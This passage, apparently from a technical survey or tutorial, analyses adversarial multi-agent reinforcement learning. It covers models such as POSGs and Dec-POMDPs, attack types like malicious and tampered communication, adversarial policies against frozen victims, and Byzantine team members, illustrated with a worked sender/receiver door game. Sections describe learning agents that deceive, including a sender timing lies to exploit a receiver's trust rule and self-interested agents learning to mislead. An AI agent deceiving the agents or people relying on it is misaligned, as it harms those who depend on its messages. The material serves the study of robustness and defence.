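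They first used an existing solver to find an equilibrium pair of policies, under which the dealer wins 0.0625 coins per game on average. Then they fixed the dealer's policy and built the gambler's POMDP. Each state was a position in the game tree, which includes the cards and all the betting so far, and therefore everything the dealer's policy depends on. A gambler holding the 4, for example, starts by giving each of the other seven cards probability 1/7. If the dealer bets, the gambler raises the probability of the cards on which the dealer's policy bets often. Only a few such beliefs can occur, which allowed them to solve the POMDP exactly. They then did the same with the roles reversed.

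Both resulting policies earned exactly what the original pair had earned. That was the most anyone could earn against those opponents, so the result confirms that the method works. It doesn't show how much the method would earn against a weak player, although that was a large part of the motivation. The original policies are safe but aren't designed to exploit mistakes.

The calculated policies may also have a weakness that the experiment could not reveal, because a best response to one opponent can be easy for another to exploit. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, discuss a similar problem using matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. Always playing heads is as good as any other strategy against an opponent that chooses at random, but it loses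 every time to an opponent that expects heads.

### When the other agents learn too

The reduction relies on $\pi_j$ staying the same. If agent $j$ is learning, its policy changes between episodes, and so do the transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*. The rules of the game stay the same, but if agent $i$ averages over its past experience, it includes experience with policies that agent $j$ no longer uses.

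For example, suppose a sender and a receiver play the two-door game repeatedly, and the receiver finds out after each round where the prize was. The receiver follows the message as long as more than 70% of past messages were right, and otherwise uses its sensor. The sender tells the truth for 100 rounds and then always lies. After $n$ lies, the average accuracy is $100/(100+n)$, which stays above 0.7 until $n = 43$. The receiver therefore loses 43 rounds in a row before it switches to its sensor.

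At that point it has won 100 of 143 rounds, almost exactly the number it would have won on average using the sensor alone. The lies have wiped out its gains from the honest messages. A longer honest period would lead to a longer losing streak, lasting 429 rounds after 1,000 truthful ones.

The receiver could give more weight to recent rounds, as the Q-learning update does. If each new result counts for 10% of the estimate, an estimate that starts at 1 drops below 0.7 after four lies. But over a noisy channel, the same receiver may abandon an honest sender, since three garbled messages in a row would bring an estimate of 0.9 below 0.7.

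A sender that knows the original averaging rule can do more damage than one that simply starts lying. The receiver follows the message only when the average is above 0.7, so the sender can lie then and tell the truth the rest of the time. This keeps the average around 0.7, so about three rounds in ten are lies, and the receiver loses all of them. In the other seven it uses its sensor and wins 70% of the time. Overall it wins 49% of rounds, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Although the receiver's policy keeps changing, its learning rule is fixed, so the sender is exploiting a fixed opponent if the whole run counts as one long game.

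Opponents that react also make it harder to judge how well an agent has learned. A common measure is *regret*, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned. The usual version assumes that the opponent would have behaved the same way whichever policy the agent used. Suppose a sender knows the receiver's current policy, and tells the truth if that policy ignores messages but sends a random letter otherwise. A receiver that always uses its sensor wins 70% of rounds and sees only true messages, so its regret by the usual measure is 30 wins per hundred rounds. But it could not have gained those wins by using the messages, because the sender would then have sent random letters.

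Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, uses *policy regret* instead. Over $K$ episodes it is

$$\max_{\pi^*} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[ V^{\pi^*}(R_\infty(\pi^*)) - V^{\pi^k}(g^k) \bigr]$$

where $V^{\pi}(g)$ is the learner's expected reward from policy $\pi$ against response $g$, $g^k$ is the opponent's actual response in episode $k$, and $R_\infty(\pi^*)$ is how the opponent would respond if the learner had used $\pi^*$ all along. The receiver that always uses its sensor has a policy regret of zero.

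Arora gives an algorithm whose policy regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The guarantee holds if the opponent responds only to the learner's last few policies, or if its memory of older ones fades quickly enough. No algorithm can give such a guarantee against an opponent with unlimited memory. For example, the receiver's action in the first round might determine whether the sender sends random letters forever, and the receiver cannot know the right action in advance or undo a wrong one. Arora also assumes that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the opponent's behaviour. The sender in the previous example breaks this assumption, since it stops telling the truth as soon as the receiver gives messages any weight.

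### Training several agents at once

The simplest way to train several agents is *independent learning*, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. However, the agents may keep adapting to each other without ever settling on fixed policies. Suppose the sender in the two-door game wants the receiver to lose. If the sender is truthful, the receiver learns to follow the message. The sender then learns to lie, the receiver learns to do the opposite of the message, and the sender learns to tell the truth again. According to Murphy, *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, can produce the same kind of cycle in games with hidden information, and the resulting policies can be easy to exploit.

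One remedy is *fictitious play*, in which each agent responds to the average of what the others have done so far instead of their latest policy. If both players in a finite two-player zero-sum game do this, their average policies approach an equilibrium. The receiver that lost 43 rounds in a row was following essentially this rule, but its opponent was not, so the guarantee did not apply.

*Centralised training with decentralised execution* deals with the instability by letting the learning algorithm use every agent's observations and actions during training. Each finished policy still depends only on its own agent's history. A common design trains two networks for each agent. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates future reward. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the actor will never have. In the two-door game, the receiver cannot distinguish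 a change in the sender's policy from bad luck using only its own observations. A critic that also observes the prize, the message and the sensor reading can distinguish losses caused by a false message from those caused by a wrong sensor reading.

When the agents share a reward, the algorithm can also learn one joint estimate of future reward and split it into a part for each agent. *Value decomposition networks* assume that the joint estimate is the sum of these parts, so the team's total is highest when each agent maximises its own part. This assumption fails for the two rescuers in the previous section, because their penalty for entering different doors depends on the combination of their choices, which no sum of separate scores can represent. *QMIX* relaxes the assumption by using a network to combine the parts, requiring only that the total never falls when one agent's part rises.

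Centralised training needs someone who controls all the agents and can record what they see. The designer of a warehouse fleet can do this for the fleet, but an outside adversary will not share its observations. The designer can instead train a simulated adversary alongside the fleet. Once deployed, however, each member of the fleet must act on its own history alone, and a real adversary may behave in ways the simulated one never did.

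### Best responses and equilibria

Since a policy's return depends on the other agents' policies, there are several ways to define a good policy. A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the most against fixed policies of the others:

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for those fixed policies. The reduction to a POMDP is a method for finding one. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest.

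An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. In the cooperative two-door game, an honest sender and a receiver that follows the message form an equilibrium in which they always win. A sender that always sends L and a receiver that uses its sensor form another, in which they win only 70% of the time. The receiver cannot learn anything from a message that never varies, and the sender has no reason to vary a message that the receiver ignores. Agents from different equilibria may also be incompatible. A receiver that has learned to do the opposite of what a lying sender says will lose every round with an honest sender from another training run.

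Any POSG that lasts a fixed number of steps and has finitely many agents, states, actions and observations has at least one equilibrium, as long as the agents can randomise and remember their full histories. Oliehoek and colleagues credit Hespanha and Prandini (2001) with proving this for two players. For more players, it follows from older theorems by Nash and Kuhn about game trees, because such a POSG can be written as a finite tree. The agents must be able to randomise because some games, such as matching pennies, have no equilibrium in deterministic policies. Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't help to find one, which can be very hard, as a later section describes.

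Two-player zero-sum games are simpler because all their equilibria give the same expected return, the *game value*. This is the most that one player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and the lowest return to which the opponent can hold that player. In the two-door game with a hostile sender, the value to the receiver is 0.7, because the receiver can guarantee 0.7 by using its sensor and the sender can prevent anything better by always sending L.

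*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium in such a game. Let $u$ be the first player's expected return if only the first player switches to a best response, and let $l$ be the first player's expected return if only the second player does. Murphy defines exploitability as $(u - l)/2$.

Suppose a receiver follows messages and the sender happens to be honest. A best-responding receiver would win every round against this sender, and a best-responding sender would make this receiver lose every round, so exploitability is $(1 - 0)/2 = 0.5$. If the receiver instead uses its sensor and the sender always sends L, exploitability is $(0.7 - 0.7)/2 = 0$.

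Researchers often estimate exploitability by training an opponent against the fixed policy, as Littman did with his soccer players. This method can show that a policy is weak, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the policy is robust, because the trained opponent may not be the best possible one and might have succeeded with more training.

### Committing to a policy first

In a *Stackelberg* game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower chooses a best response to it. The owner of a trained agent is in the leader's position if an adversary can study the agent before attacking. The follower knows the leader's policy but may not know the leader's next action, since the leader acts on observations the follower has not seen.

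Chang and colleagues used this setup to model a plant that makes liquid egg and an attacker who wants to poison the product. The plant's manager, as leader, wants high output and low vulnerability. For each of the manager's 64 possible policies, they found an approximate best response for the attacker by solving a POMDP. They then discarded every policy that some alternative beat on one measure without doing worse on the other, which left five. The most productive of the five was about seven times as vulnerable as the safest, and the safest produced 31% less than the maximum output. These figures come from a simplified model, but they show why a defender with more than one aim may not want the most secure policy.

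They considered only deterministic policies for the manager because those are easier to carry out. This restriction can hurt a leader, because a follower can exploit a deterministic policy, as Littman's soccer challengers did. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, a leader that can randomise can still guarantee the game value. When the players' interests overlap, committing first can even help. If the sender in the cooperative two-door game commits to telling the truth, the receiver's best response is to follow the message, and the two avoid the equilibrium that wins only 70% of the time.

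The follower can never do worse by observing more, because it faces a fixed policy and can always ignore the extra information. Chang and colleagues warn that players in general lack this guarantee. If a better-informed leader chooses a different policy, the follower will respond differently too, and the leader may end up worse off.

### Modelling what the other agents believe

In an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the others, but an agent facing an unfamiliar agent does not know which equilibrium the other is following, if any. The *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed in 2005, models the problem from a single agent's perspective. The agent keeps a belief over the state of the world and over possible models of the other agents. A model can include another agent's rewards and beliefs, so the agent can predict the other's actions by working out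 which would be best given those rewards and beliefs.

Suppose a receiver thinks there is an 80% chance that its sender is friendly and honest, and a 20% chance that it is hostile and will lie because it expects the receiver to believe its messages. If the message is L and the sensor reads R, the probability that the prize is behind L is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so the receiver should follow the message. If the message turns out to be false, the receiver knows the sender is hostile.

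This gives the agent a definite recommendation without assuming that everyone plays an equilibrium. It also lets the agent learn from another player's behaviour whether that player is a friend or an enemy, which a fixed assumption about the player would not allow.

The main difficulty is that the other agent may be reasoning in the same way. A hostile sender that expects to be believed will lie. A receiver that foresees this will do the opposite of what the message says, and a sender that foresees the receiver's response will tell the truth. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, so in practice the modeller has to stop it at some depth. In this example, changing the depth by one step can reverse the recommendation. Each extra level also adds planning problems to solve. If an agent considers ten possible models of its opponent, each of which includes ten models of the agent, and so on,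 three levels involve a thousand models.

The method also depends on the models the agent starts with. Murphy cites a result that two agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and respond optimally to those beliefs will eventually reach an equilibrium, provided neither has ruled out what the other actually does. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, so a receiver that has never considered a sender that tells the truth for 100 rounds and then lies will not predict the change, however carefully it reasons about the senders it has considered.

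## Which models can represent which attacks

Standen and colleagues base their claim about POSGs on a comparison of eight mathematical models. For each model, they ask which of the five kinds of attack it can represent.

### Five kinds of attack

In an *action perturbation*, the adversary changes the action the victim has chosen. In the two-door game, for example, the receiver chooses door L and the adversary makes it open door R. The survey cites five papers on such attacks, most of which used simulated robots. The damage can outlast the altered step, because the change may put the victim in a state it never learned to handle.

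In an *observation perturbation*, the adversary changes what the victim sees without changing the world, for example by flipping the receiver's sensor reading. This is by far the most studied kind, with at least thirty named attacks in the survey. Some make tiny changes across a whole image, while *patch attacks* make large changes to a small area. Others rotate the image or swap its colours, which a person would easily cope with.

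In a *communication perturbation*, an honest sender sends L, but the adversary intercepts the message and delivers R. Attackers who alter images usually keep the changes small so that nobody notices. Standen and colleagues point out that this limit may not apply to messages, because people often cannot read the codes that learning agents invent. An adversary could then replace the whole message.

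In *malicious communication*, the sender is the adversary and deliberately sends a misleading message. This needs no interception, so it may be easier to carry out. Standen and colleagues also expect it to be easier to defend against, since the message does not come from a trusted source.

In a *natural adversarial example*, the adversary misleads another player through its own actions in the game, without tampering or sending messages. Suppose the adversary is a third player who can stand in front of either door, and the receiver has learned from past games that players gather where the prize is. If the adversary stands at the wrong door, the receiver chooses that door even though its observation is accurate. Standen and colleagues call this the most feasible of the five attacks, because the adversary only needs to be able to act, but also the most difficult and least effective. They give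 no measurements for this comparison and list measuring the impact of different kinds of attack as future work.

Malicious communication and communication perturbations can look identical to the victim. In both, the receiver gets the message R when the prize is behind L. In malicious communication, the sender chose R and the channel delivered it correctly, whereas in a communication perturbation, the sender chose L and something changed it on the way. The observation function of the two-door game gives zero probability to the receiver getting R when the sender chose L, so no policies of the sender and receiver can produce a perturbation. This is why, in the survey, the POSG can represent malicious communication but not communication perturbations.

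### The survey's table

| Model | Observation perturbation | Action perturbation | Communication perturbation | Malicious communication | Natural adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | No | No | No | No | No |
| POMDP | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dec-POMDP | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stochastic game | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| POSG | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilistic action-robust MDP | No | Yes | No | No | No |
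| Noisy action-robust MDP | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| State-adversarial MDP | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The last three models each add one form of tampering to the ordinary MDP. For example, suppose a single agent can see the prize and has to pick a door. In the *probabilistic action-robust MDP*, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the adversary always picks the wrong door, the agent wins 90% of the time instead of 100%.

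The *noisy action-robust MDP* adds a disturbance of limited size to the action, so it suits actions that are numbers. If an agent chooses to steer a car 10 degrees to the left, the actual steering angle might be anywhere between 8 and 12 degrees.

In the *state-adversarial MDP*, a function $v$ replaces the state the agent sees with a false state $v(s)$, while the transitions and rewards still depend on the true state $s$. If $v$ always swaps the doors, an agent that acts as if $v(s)$ were the true state never wins.

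According to the table, none of the eight models can represent communication perturbation. Standen and colleagues propose extended games for the tampering attacks, but a later section explains how tampering can also be modeled as an extra player's move.

### Why the survey credits games with two of the attacks

The survey's reasons are short. An MDP or a POMDP has no adversary, and a Dec-POMDP has no competing reward. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

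1. Malicious communication and natural adversarial examples consist of actions that the rules of the game already allow.
2. The adversary chooses these actions to serve its own reward, which conflicts with the victim's.
3. An MDP or a POMDP has one decision-maker, and everything else in it is a fixed rule.
4. A Dec-POMDP has several decision-makers but only one reward function.

If all four are true, none of these three models can represent both a victim and an adversary with its own goal. Stochastic games and POSGs can, because they give every agent its own actions and reward.

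The conflict between the agents' rewards can be partial. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that maximises only its own reward. They argue that such an agent will learn to mislead others when the agents compete for a limited resource, even though nobody designed it to do harm.

For example, suppose the sender in the two-door game owns door L and earns 1 whenever the receiver opens it. Against a receiver that follows messages, the sender should always send L, and the receiver then wins half the time. A sender rewarded when the receiver loses would instead lie every time, and the receiver would never win. A POSG can represent either sender, with only the sender's reward function changed.

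The adversary's designer may not know the victim's reward. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore rewarded the adversary for visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victim and delays to its task. These signs may be only loosely related to the reward the victim lost, so it is useful that the model defines the adversary's reward separately from the victim's.

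### A fixed liar and one that adapts

The two-door game shows which part of the argument is correct. In this version, the sender loses 1 whenever the receiver wins, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the receiver's probability of winning.

| Receiver's policy | Sender tells the truth | Sender lies | Sender always sends L | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the message | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
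| Do the opposite | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Use the sensor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose the receiver's owner has watched the sender lie in every past game and builds a POMDP from those observations. The lie becomes part of the observation function, so in this model the message always names the wrong door. The optimal policy is to choose the other door, which gives an expected return of 1.0.

This is correct as long as the sender keeps lying. But a sender that learns of the new policy will start telling the truth, and the receiver will lose every game. The POMDP cannot represent this change, because its observation function does not depend on the receiver's policy. The game value is 0.7, which the receiver can guarantee by using its sensor.

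A POMDP can include a sender that reacts to the receiver, provided the modeller knows the rule the sender follows. Suppose the sender alternates between lying and telling the truth, switching each time the receiver wins. If the state includes whether the sender is currently lying, the optimal receiver inverts the message when the sender lies and follows it otherwise, and so wins every game. A sender that worked out this policy could again make the receiver lose every time. The modeller can add that reaction to the POMDP too, but the sender's response to each new receiver policy always has to be specified by the modeller, because solving a POMDP optimises only the receiver's policy.

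The Dec-POMDP fails for a different reason. The sender and receiver share a reward, so the sender has no incentive to attack. The sender can still lie, and the model gives the resulting return, which is 0 if the receiver trusts the sender. But any solution method will reject this as a bad joint policy.

The survey's table applies a stricter standard to these models than to the three modified MDPs. The definition of a state-adversarial MDP includes the function $v$, which distorts what the agent sees, but no reward for the adversary who chooses it. If such a function is enough to represent observation perturbation, then an observation function that includes false messages should be enough to represent malicious communication, and the POMDP should have a "yes" in the fourth column. If a model must also give the adversary its own goal, the modified MDPs do not fully qualify either.

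### Making the adversary the single agent

The decision-maker in a single-agent model can be the attacker instead of the victim. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) starts with a two-player stochastic game in which the adversary and the victim have separate rewards, then freezes the victim's policy, which leaves the adversary with an ordinary MDP. This is the previous section's reduction for fixed opponents, with the attacker as the learner. In the two-door game, if the receiver's policy is frozen so that it follows messages, the sender has a simple problem, which it solves by lying.

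A frozen victim is a common exception to the claim that single-agent models cannot represent these attacks. Of the six papers on natural adversarial examples in the survey, three used an MDP or a variant of one. Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then leave it unchanged, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

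However, the adversary's problem is not always an ordinary MDP. In their experiments with simulated robots, ten of the eleven victims used networks with memory, so their next actions could depend on their history as well as the current state. The adversary could not observe that history. Each robot also observed the positions of its opponent's joints but not their velocities. Strictly speaking, the adversary therefore faced a POMDP.

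Peng and colleagues do the same with larger groups. They fix the policies of all agents except the attackers, which learn to work together against a chosen victim. If the attackers share a reward, this is a Dec-POMDP in which all the agents are adversaries and the victim is part of the environment. So a Dec-POMDP can also represent adversaries that pursue their own goal, as long as the victim's policy stays fixed.

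A single-agent model is therefore enough to find a weakness in a policy that no longer changes. Repairing the policy is harder because a repair changes the adversary's problem. Once the receiver starts inverting messages, the transitions in the sender's MDP change, and lying becomes the sender's worst choice. Gleave and colleagues encountered this problem when they retrained a victim against one adversary and then found a new adversary that beat it. Choosing the receiver's policy while allowing for the sender's response requires a model in which both agents can choose their policies.

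### Worst cases over a set of environments

Another objection comes from *robust MDPs*, which predate most of this literature. In a robust MDP, the designer specifies an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$ of possible transition functions and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, T)$$

where $J(\pi, T)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the transition function is $T$. The set could contain one transition function for each thing an adversary might do. The model would then describe an agent under attack without mentioning a second agent.

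In the two-door game, let the set contain every sender that tells the truth with some probability $q$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the receiver follows the message with probability $x$, does the opposite with probability $y$, and otherwise uses its sensor. It wins with probability

$$xq + y(1-q) + 0.7(1 - x - y)$$

The worst value of $q$ is 0 if $x$ is larger than $y$, and 1 if $y$ is larger. In either case the receiver wins with probability $\min(x, y) + 0.7(1 - x - y)$, which is highest when both $x$ and $y$ are zero. The robust policy therefore ignores the message and wins 70% of the time, just as in the zero-sum game.

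This match is to be expected, since the formula has two choices in it, one that raises the return and one that lowers it. Ahuja (2026), in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, proves the equivalence for a class of POMDPs in which an adversary chooses the probabilities of the hidden starting states. The test case is the board game Battleship, where one player hides ships on a grid and the other tries to sink them in as few shots as possible. With a finite number of steps, actions, observations and hidden layouts, Ahuja shows that

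$$\min_{\mu} \max_{\rho} V(\mu, \rho) = \max_{\rho} \min_{\mu} V(\mu, \rho)$$

where $\mu$ is the shooter's random mixture of policies, $\rho$ is the hider's distribution over layouts, and $V$ is the expected number of shots. Neither side gains by knowing the other's mixture in advance, which is what one expects of a finite zero-sum game.

Ahuja also shows that a fixed shooter always has a worst opponent at an extreme point of the set of allowed distributions. In the calculation above, the worst sender for a given receiver either always lies or always tells the truth. But a receiver that knows which of these two senders it faces can win every game. Only a sender with $q$ between 0.3 and 0.7 holds every receiver to 0.7. A designer who keeps retraining the receiver against its current worst case may therefore cycle without converging.

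The method can still be useful. Agents that trained on unusual ship layouts as well as ordinary ones coped much better with spread-out ships, and the average gap between their results on spread-out layouts and on uniformly random ones fell from 10.3 shots to 3.1. However, this tests robustness to changes the designer anticipated, in a game where the adversary acts only once.

The uncertainty set also has to specify when the adversary may choose, because the same possible messages can do more or less harm depending on the timing. Suppose the two-door game lasts ten rounds and the receiver finds out after each one where the prize was. If the sender must commit at the start to always lying or always telling the truth, the receiver is unsure only in the first round, and its expected total is 9.7. If the sender can choose again each round, it can lie with probability 1/2 each time, which lowers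 the receiver's expected total to 7.

A robust MDP is therefore a zero-sum game in different notation, and it can represent these attacks when the adversary only wants to hurt the victim. It does not fit the sender that owns door L, because that sender's aims conflict with the receiver's only some of the time. The survey's claim holds for plain MDPs and POMDPs, which are the single-agent models in its table apart from the three modified ones. The claim would be false if "single-agent models" included robust MDPs.

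### Attacks in papers that use Dec-POMDPs

The survey cites two papers on malicious communication and lists both under models that, according to its own table, cannot represent such attacks. It lists Qu and colleagues' paper, on vehicles that conspire to mislead a traffic-signal controller, under MDPs, and Blumenkamp and Prorok's paper under Dec-POMDPs.

Under the heading "Markov Decision Process", Blumenkamp and Prorok define what they call a stochastic game, in which each agent has a private observation and its own reward. In the terms used here, that is a POSG with an added rule for which agents can communicate at each step. They first train a cooperative team, then replace one member with a self-interested agent and let only that agent learn. The original team's problem may be close to a Dec-POMDP, but modeling the attack requires a separate reward for the self-interested agent.

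The survey also lists *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) under a version of the Dec-POMDP with communication. The paper studies attacks on messages within a cooperative team and defenses against them, treating the contest between attacker and defender as a two-player zero-sum game. The team may share one reward, but the attacker's reward is the opposite.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stays closer to the original model. It defines a "Joint-Adversarial Dec-POMDP" by adding two functions to the usual Dec-POMDP, one that alters the team's observations and one that alters its actions. It then treats the attack as a change in the environment and optimises the team's policy there. For any given pair of attack functions, the team again has a cooperative problem with one reward. The attack functions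 play the same role as the fixed liar in the earlier example, with the team in place of the receiver.

In these papers, a model's name does not reliably indicate what the model contains, so a reader has to check how many reward functions it has and which policies can change. The papers do not show that a plain Dec-POMDP can represent an adversary with its own goal.

### What hidden information adds

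The survey's table lists the same two attacks for the stochastic game as for the POSG, even though players in a stochastic game see the whole state. Separate decision-makers with separate rewards are therefore enough to represent these attacks, without hidden information.

Natural adversarial examples are the clearest case of an attack that can work without hidden information. A player that stands at the wrong door can mislead a badly trained receiver even if nothing is hidden, because the receiver responds wrongly to what it sees. Gleave and colleagues therefore define their attack in a fully observed game.

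Malicious communication depends more on what the victim can see. In the standard game, an honest message adds 0.3 to the receiver's return. It adds only 0.1 if the sensor is right 90% of the time, and nothing if the receiver sees the prize. A receiver that sees the state therefore has no reason to believe a lie about it.

A learned policy might still act on a false message, even when the receiver can see the prize. If the receiver trains only with an honest sender, following the message and following its own observations both win every game, so the rewards do not distinguish the two policies and training could produce either. A receiver that learned to follow the message would lose every game against a lying sender.

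Agents can also lie about things that are not part of the state. Two warehouse robots may each see the entire warehouse and still not know what the other is about to do. If one announces that it will wait at a narrow gap and then drives through, the other may crash into it. This attack works in a fully observed game because the robots move simultaneously.

A POSG can also limit what the adversary knows. Suppose a hostile sender sees the correct door only 60% of the time, and reports the opposite of what it sees to a receiver that follows messages. The receiver wins 40% of games, but would win none if the sender always saw the correct door. In a stochastic game, the sender would observe the true state, so the model would overstate this attack. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) develops attacks for competitive settings where sensors or access rules limit what agents can see. It splits the adversary's problem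 into smaller games and models each one as a POSG.

Finally, the victim may not know whether it has an adversary. In a POSG, the hidden state can include the sender's type, and the sender's reward can depend on it. Suppose a sender is friendly and honest with probability $f$ and hostile otherwise. The receiver can guarantee a win probability of $f$ by following the message or 0.7 by using its sensor. At $f = 0.9$ it should follow the message, even though a hostile sender will then lie and win. If it treated every sender as hostile and used its sensor instead, it would win 20 fewer games per hundred on average.

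*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) extends this idea to a continuous range of adversary types, each with a different objective. Kazari and Dán call the model a "Bayesian Dec-POMDP game" and look for an equilibrium in which the agents update their beliefs about the adversary by Bayes' rule. The agents do not need to know the adversary's aim beforehand, but the model must specify the range of possible aims and how likely each one is.

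## Malicious communication: an adversary that sends its own messages

In a POSG model of malicious communication, the adversary's action set $A_j$ contains the messages it can send, and the observation function $O$ delivers the chosen message to the victim. The adversary's reward function $R_j$ may be opposed to the victim's or merely selfish, and either way it gives the adversary a reason to mislead. The attack is a policy $\pi_j$ that chooses messages for their effect on the victim.

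The possible damage depends on how much the victim relies on messages. In the two-door game, the receiver's return rises by 0.3 if it trusts an honest sender and falls by 0.7 if it trusts a liar. A more accurate sensor makes the gain smaller and the loss larger.

### Hijacked team members

The previous section distinguished malicious communication from communication perturbation by who chose the message that the channel delivered. That is hard to determine when an attacker takes control of a team member. In Xue and colleagues' attack, the hijacked agent keeps its original policies for moving and for composing messages. A third policy, the attacker's, takes the composed message $m$ and produces a change $\delta$. The agent sends $m + \delta$, or a weighted mixture of $m$ and $\delta$, so the message changes before it reaches the channel.

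Standen and colleagues count this work as one of two papers on communication perturbation, but later list it among works on malicious communication. Either label can be right, depending on which agents the modeller counts as players. If the hijacked agent is one player, the altered message is its action, and a plain POSG is enough. If the original agent remains a player with its own policy, the adversary changes its message after it has acted, and the game needs an extension.

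Whether the attacker alters existing messages or invents its own makes no difference to the victim if the attacker can turn any message into any other. It matters if the attacker can make only small changes, because what it can send then depends on what the original policy composed. It also affects the defence, because a defender can try to restore the original message only if there was one.

### A sender that may be hostile

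As the previous section noted, a receiver that does not know whether its sender is an adversary can either follow the message or use its sensor. If the sender in the two-door game is hostile with probability $p$ and otherwise truthful, the better of these policies guarantees

$$\max(1 - p,\; 0.7)$$

The receiver should therefore follow the message only while $p$ is below 0.3. At $p = 0.3$, the expected gain from trusting an honest sender, $0.3(1-p)$, equals the expected loss from trusting a liar, $0.7p$.

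No other policy guarantees more. Suppose the hostile sender tells the truth with probability $q$. The receiver then hears the truth with probability $t = 1 - p + pq$, and by the earlier calculation it can win with probability at most $\max(t, 0.7, 1-t)$. If $p$ is at most 0.3, $t$ cannot fall below 0.7, so the hostile sender does best by always lying, and the receiver wins with probability $1 - p$. If $p$ is larger, the hostile sender can choose $q$ so that $t$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and then no receiver can win with probability above 0.7.

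A hostile sender must sometimes tell the truth if the receiver expects it to be hostile. If the sender is hostile with probability $p = 0.8$ and always lies when hostile, its messages are true only 20% of the time, and a receiver that does the opposite of every message wins 80% of games. To prevent this, the hostile sender has to tell the truth at least one time in eight.

If the game is repeated, the receiver has a chance to find out which sender it has. Suppose the sender is hostile with probability $p = 0.2$, the same sender stays for ten rounds, and the receiver learns after each round where the prize was. A receiver that always follows the message averages only 8 wins in the worst case, where a hostile sender lies every round. Suppose the receiver instead follows the message until the first lie and uses its sensor from then on. A hostile sender then does the most damage by lying in the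 first round, after which the receiver wins an average of 6.3 of the remaining nine. The receiver's worst-case average is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6.3$, or 9.26 wins.

This protection weakens when one round matters much more than the rest. Suppose the tenth round is worth ten points and the others one point each. If the hostile sender lies at once, the receiver scores 12.6 on average. If it tells the truth for nine rounds and lies in the tenth, the receiver scores 9, so the hostile sender waits. Because it behaves like an honest sender for those nine rounds, the receiver's estimate of $p$ stays at 0.2, and the receiver's best choice in the last round is still to follow the message.

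### Unknown traitors in a team

A game with hidden types generalises this calculation. At the start, chance assigns each agent a *type*, hidden from the other agents, which can determine its reward or behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, trace the idea to John Harsanyi, who in 1967 modelled uncertainty about other players as a chance move.

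Li and colleagues apply this to cooperative teams in which any member might be a traitor. They use the term *Byzantine failure*, computer science's term for when a component may behave in any way, whether because it is broken or an attacker controls it. Each agent's type is 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it is adversarial, and stays fixed for the whole episode. The adversary's policy chooses the actions of an agent of type 1. A team of four has 16 possible combinations of types, but they assume at most one traitor, which leaves five.

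The agents keep a belief about the types and choose actions that do well given that belief. In the notation of the previous sections, they look for a policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid h)}\Bigl[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(\pi, \hat{\pi})\Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ lists the types, $p(\theta \mid h)$ is their probability given the history $h$, $\hat{\pi}$ is the adversary's policy, and $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return. Game theorists call such a solution *ex interim*. Li and colleagues contrast it with an *ex ante* solution, which weighs the types by their initial probabilities whatever the agents have since seen. They prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well against the worst adversary.

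Their proof relies on the belief converging to the true types. It does not converge in the last example, because the hostile sender behaves honestly for nine rounds. An adversary does no harm while it imitates an honest agent, but it can still attack later. The two solutions also differ less than they appear to if policies can depend on the whole history. For example, a receiver can decide before the game begins to follow the sender until the first lie, and so adapt to the evidence without calculating a belief.

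An explicit belief can still make such a policy easier to learn. A deployed agent can't calculate one by Bayes' rule because it doesn't have the other agents' policies, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's history, using the true types as labels. They updated the adversary faster than the team, so that the team always trained against an adversary close to the worst one for its current policy.

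They then froze each trained team and trained a new adversary to control one member at a time. In a small matrix game, a food-gathering task and a battle in the video game StarCraft II, their teams earned close to the highest reward achievable under attack and about as much as teams that knew the true types. Averaged over several kinds of attack, their teams beat the alternatives by about 6% in each of the first two tasks and by 25% in StarCraft. These adversaries replaced an agent's moves. The formulation could also cover messages, since messages are actions, but the experiments did not test that.

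### A selfish agent in a fixed team

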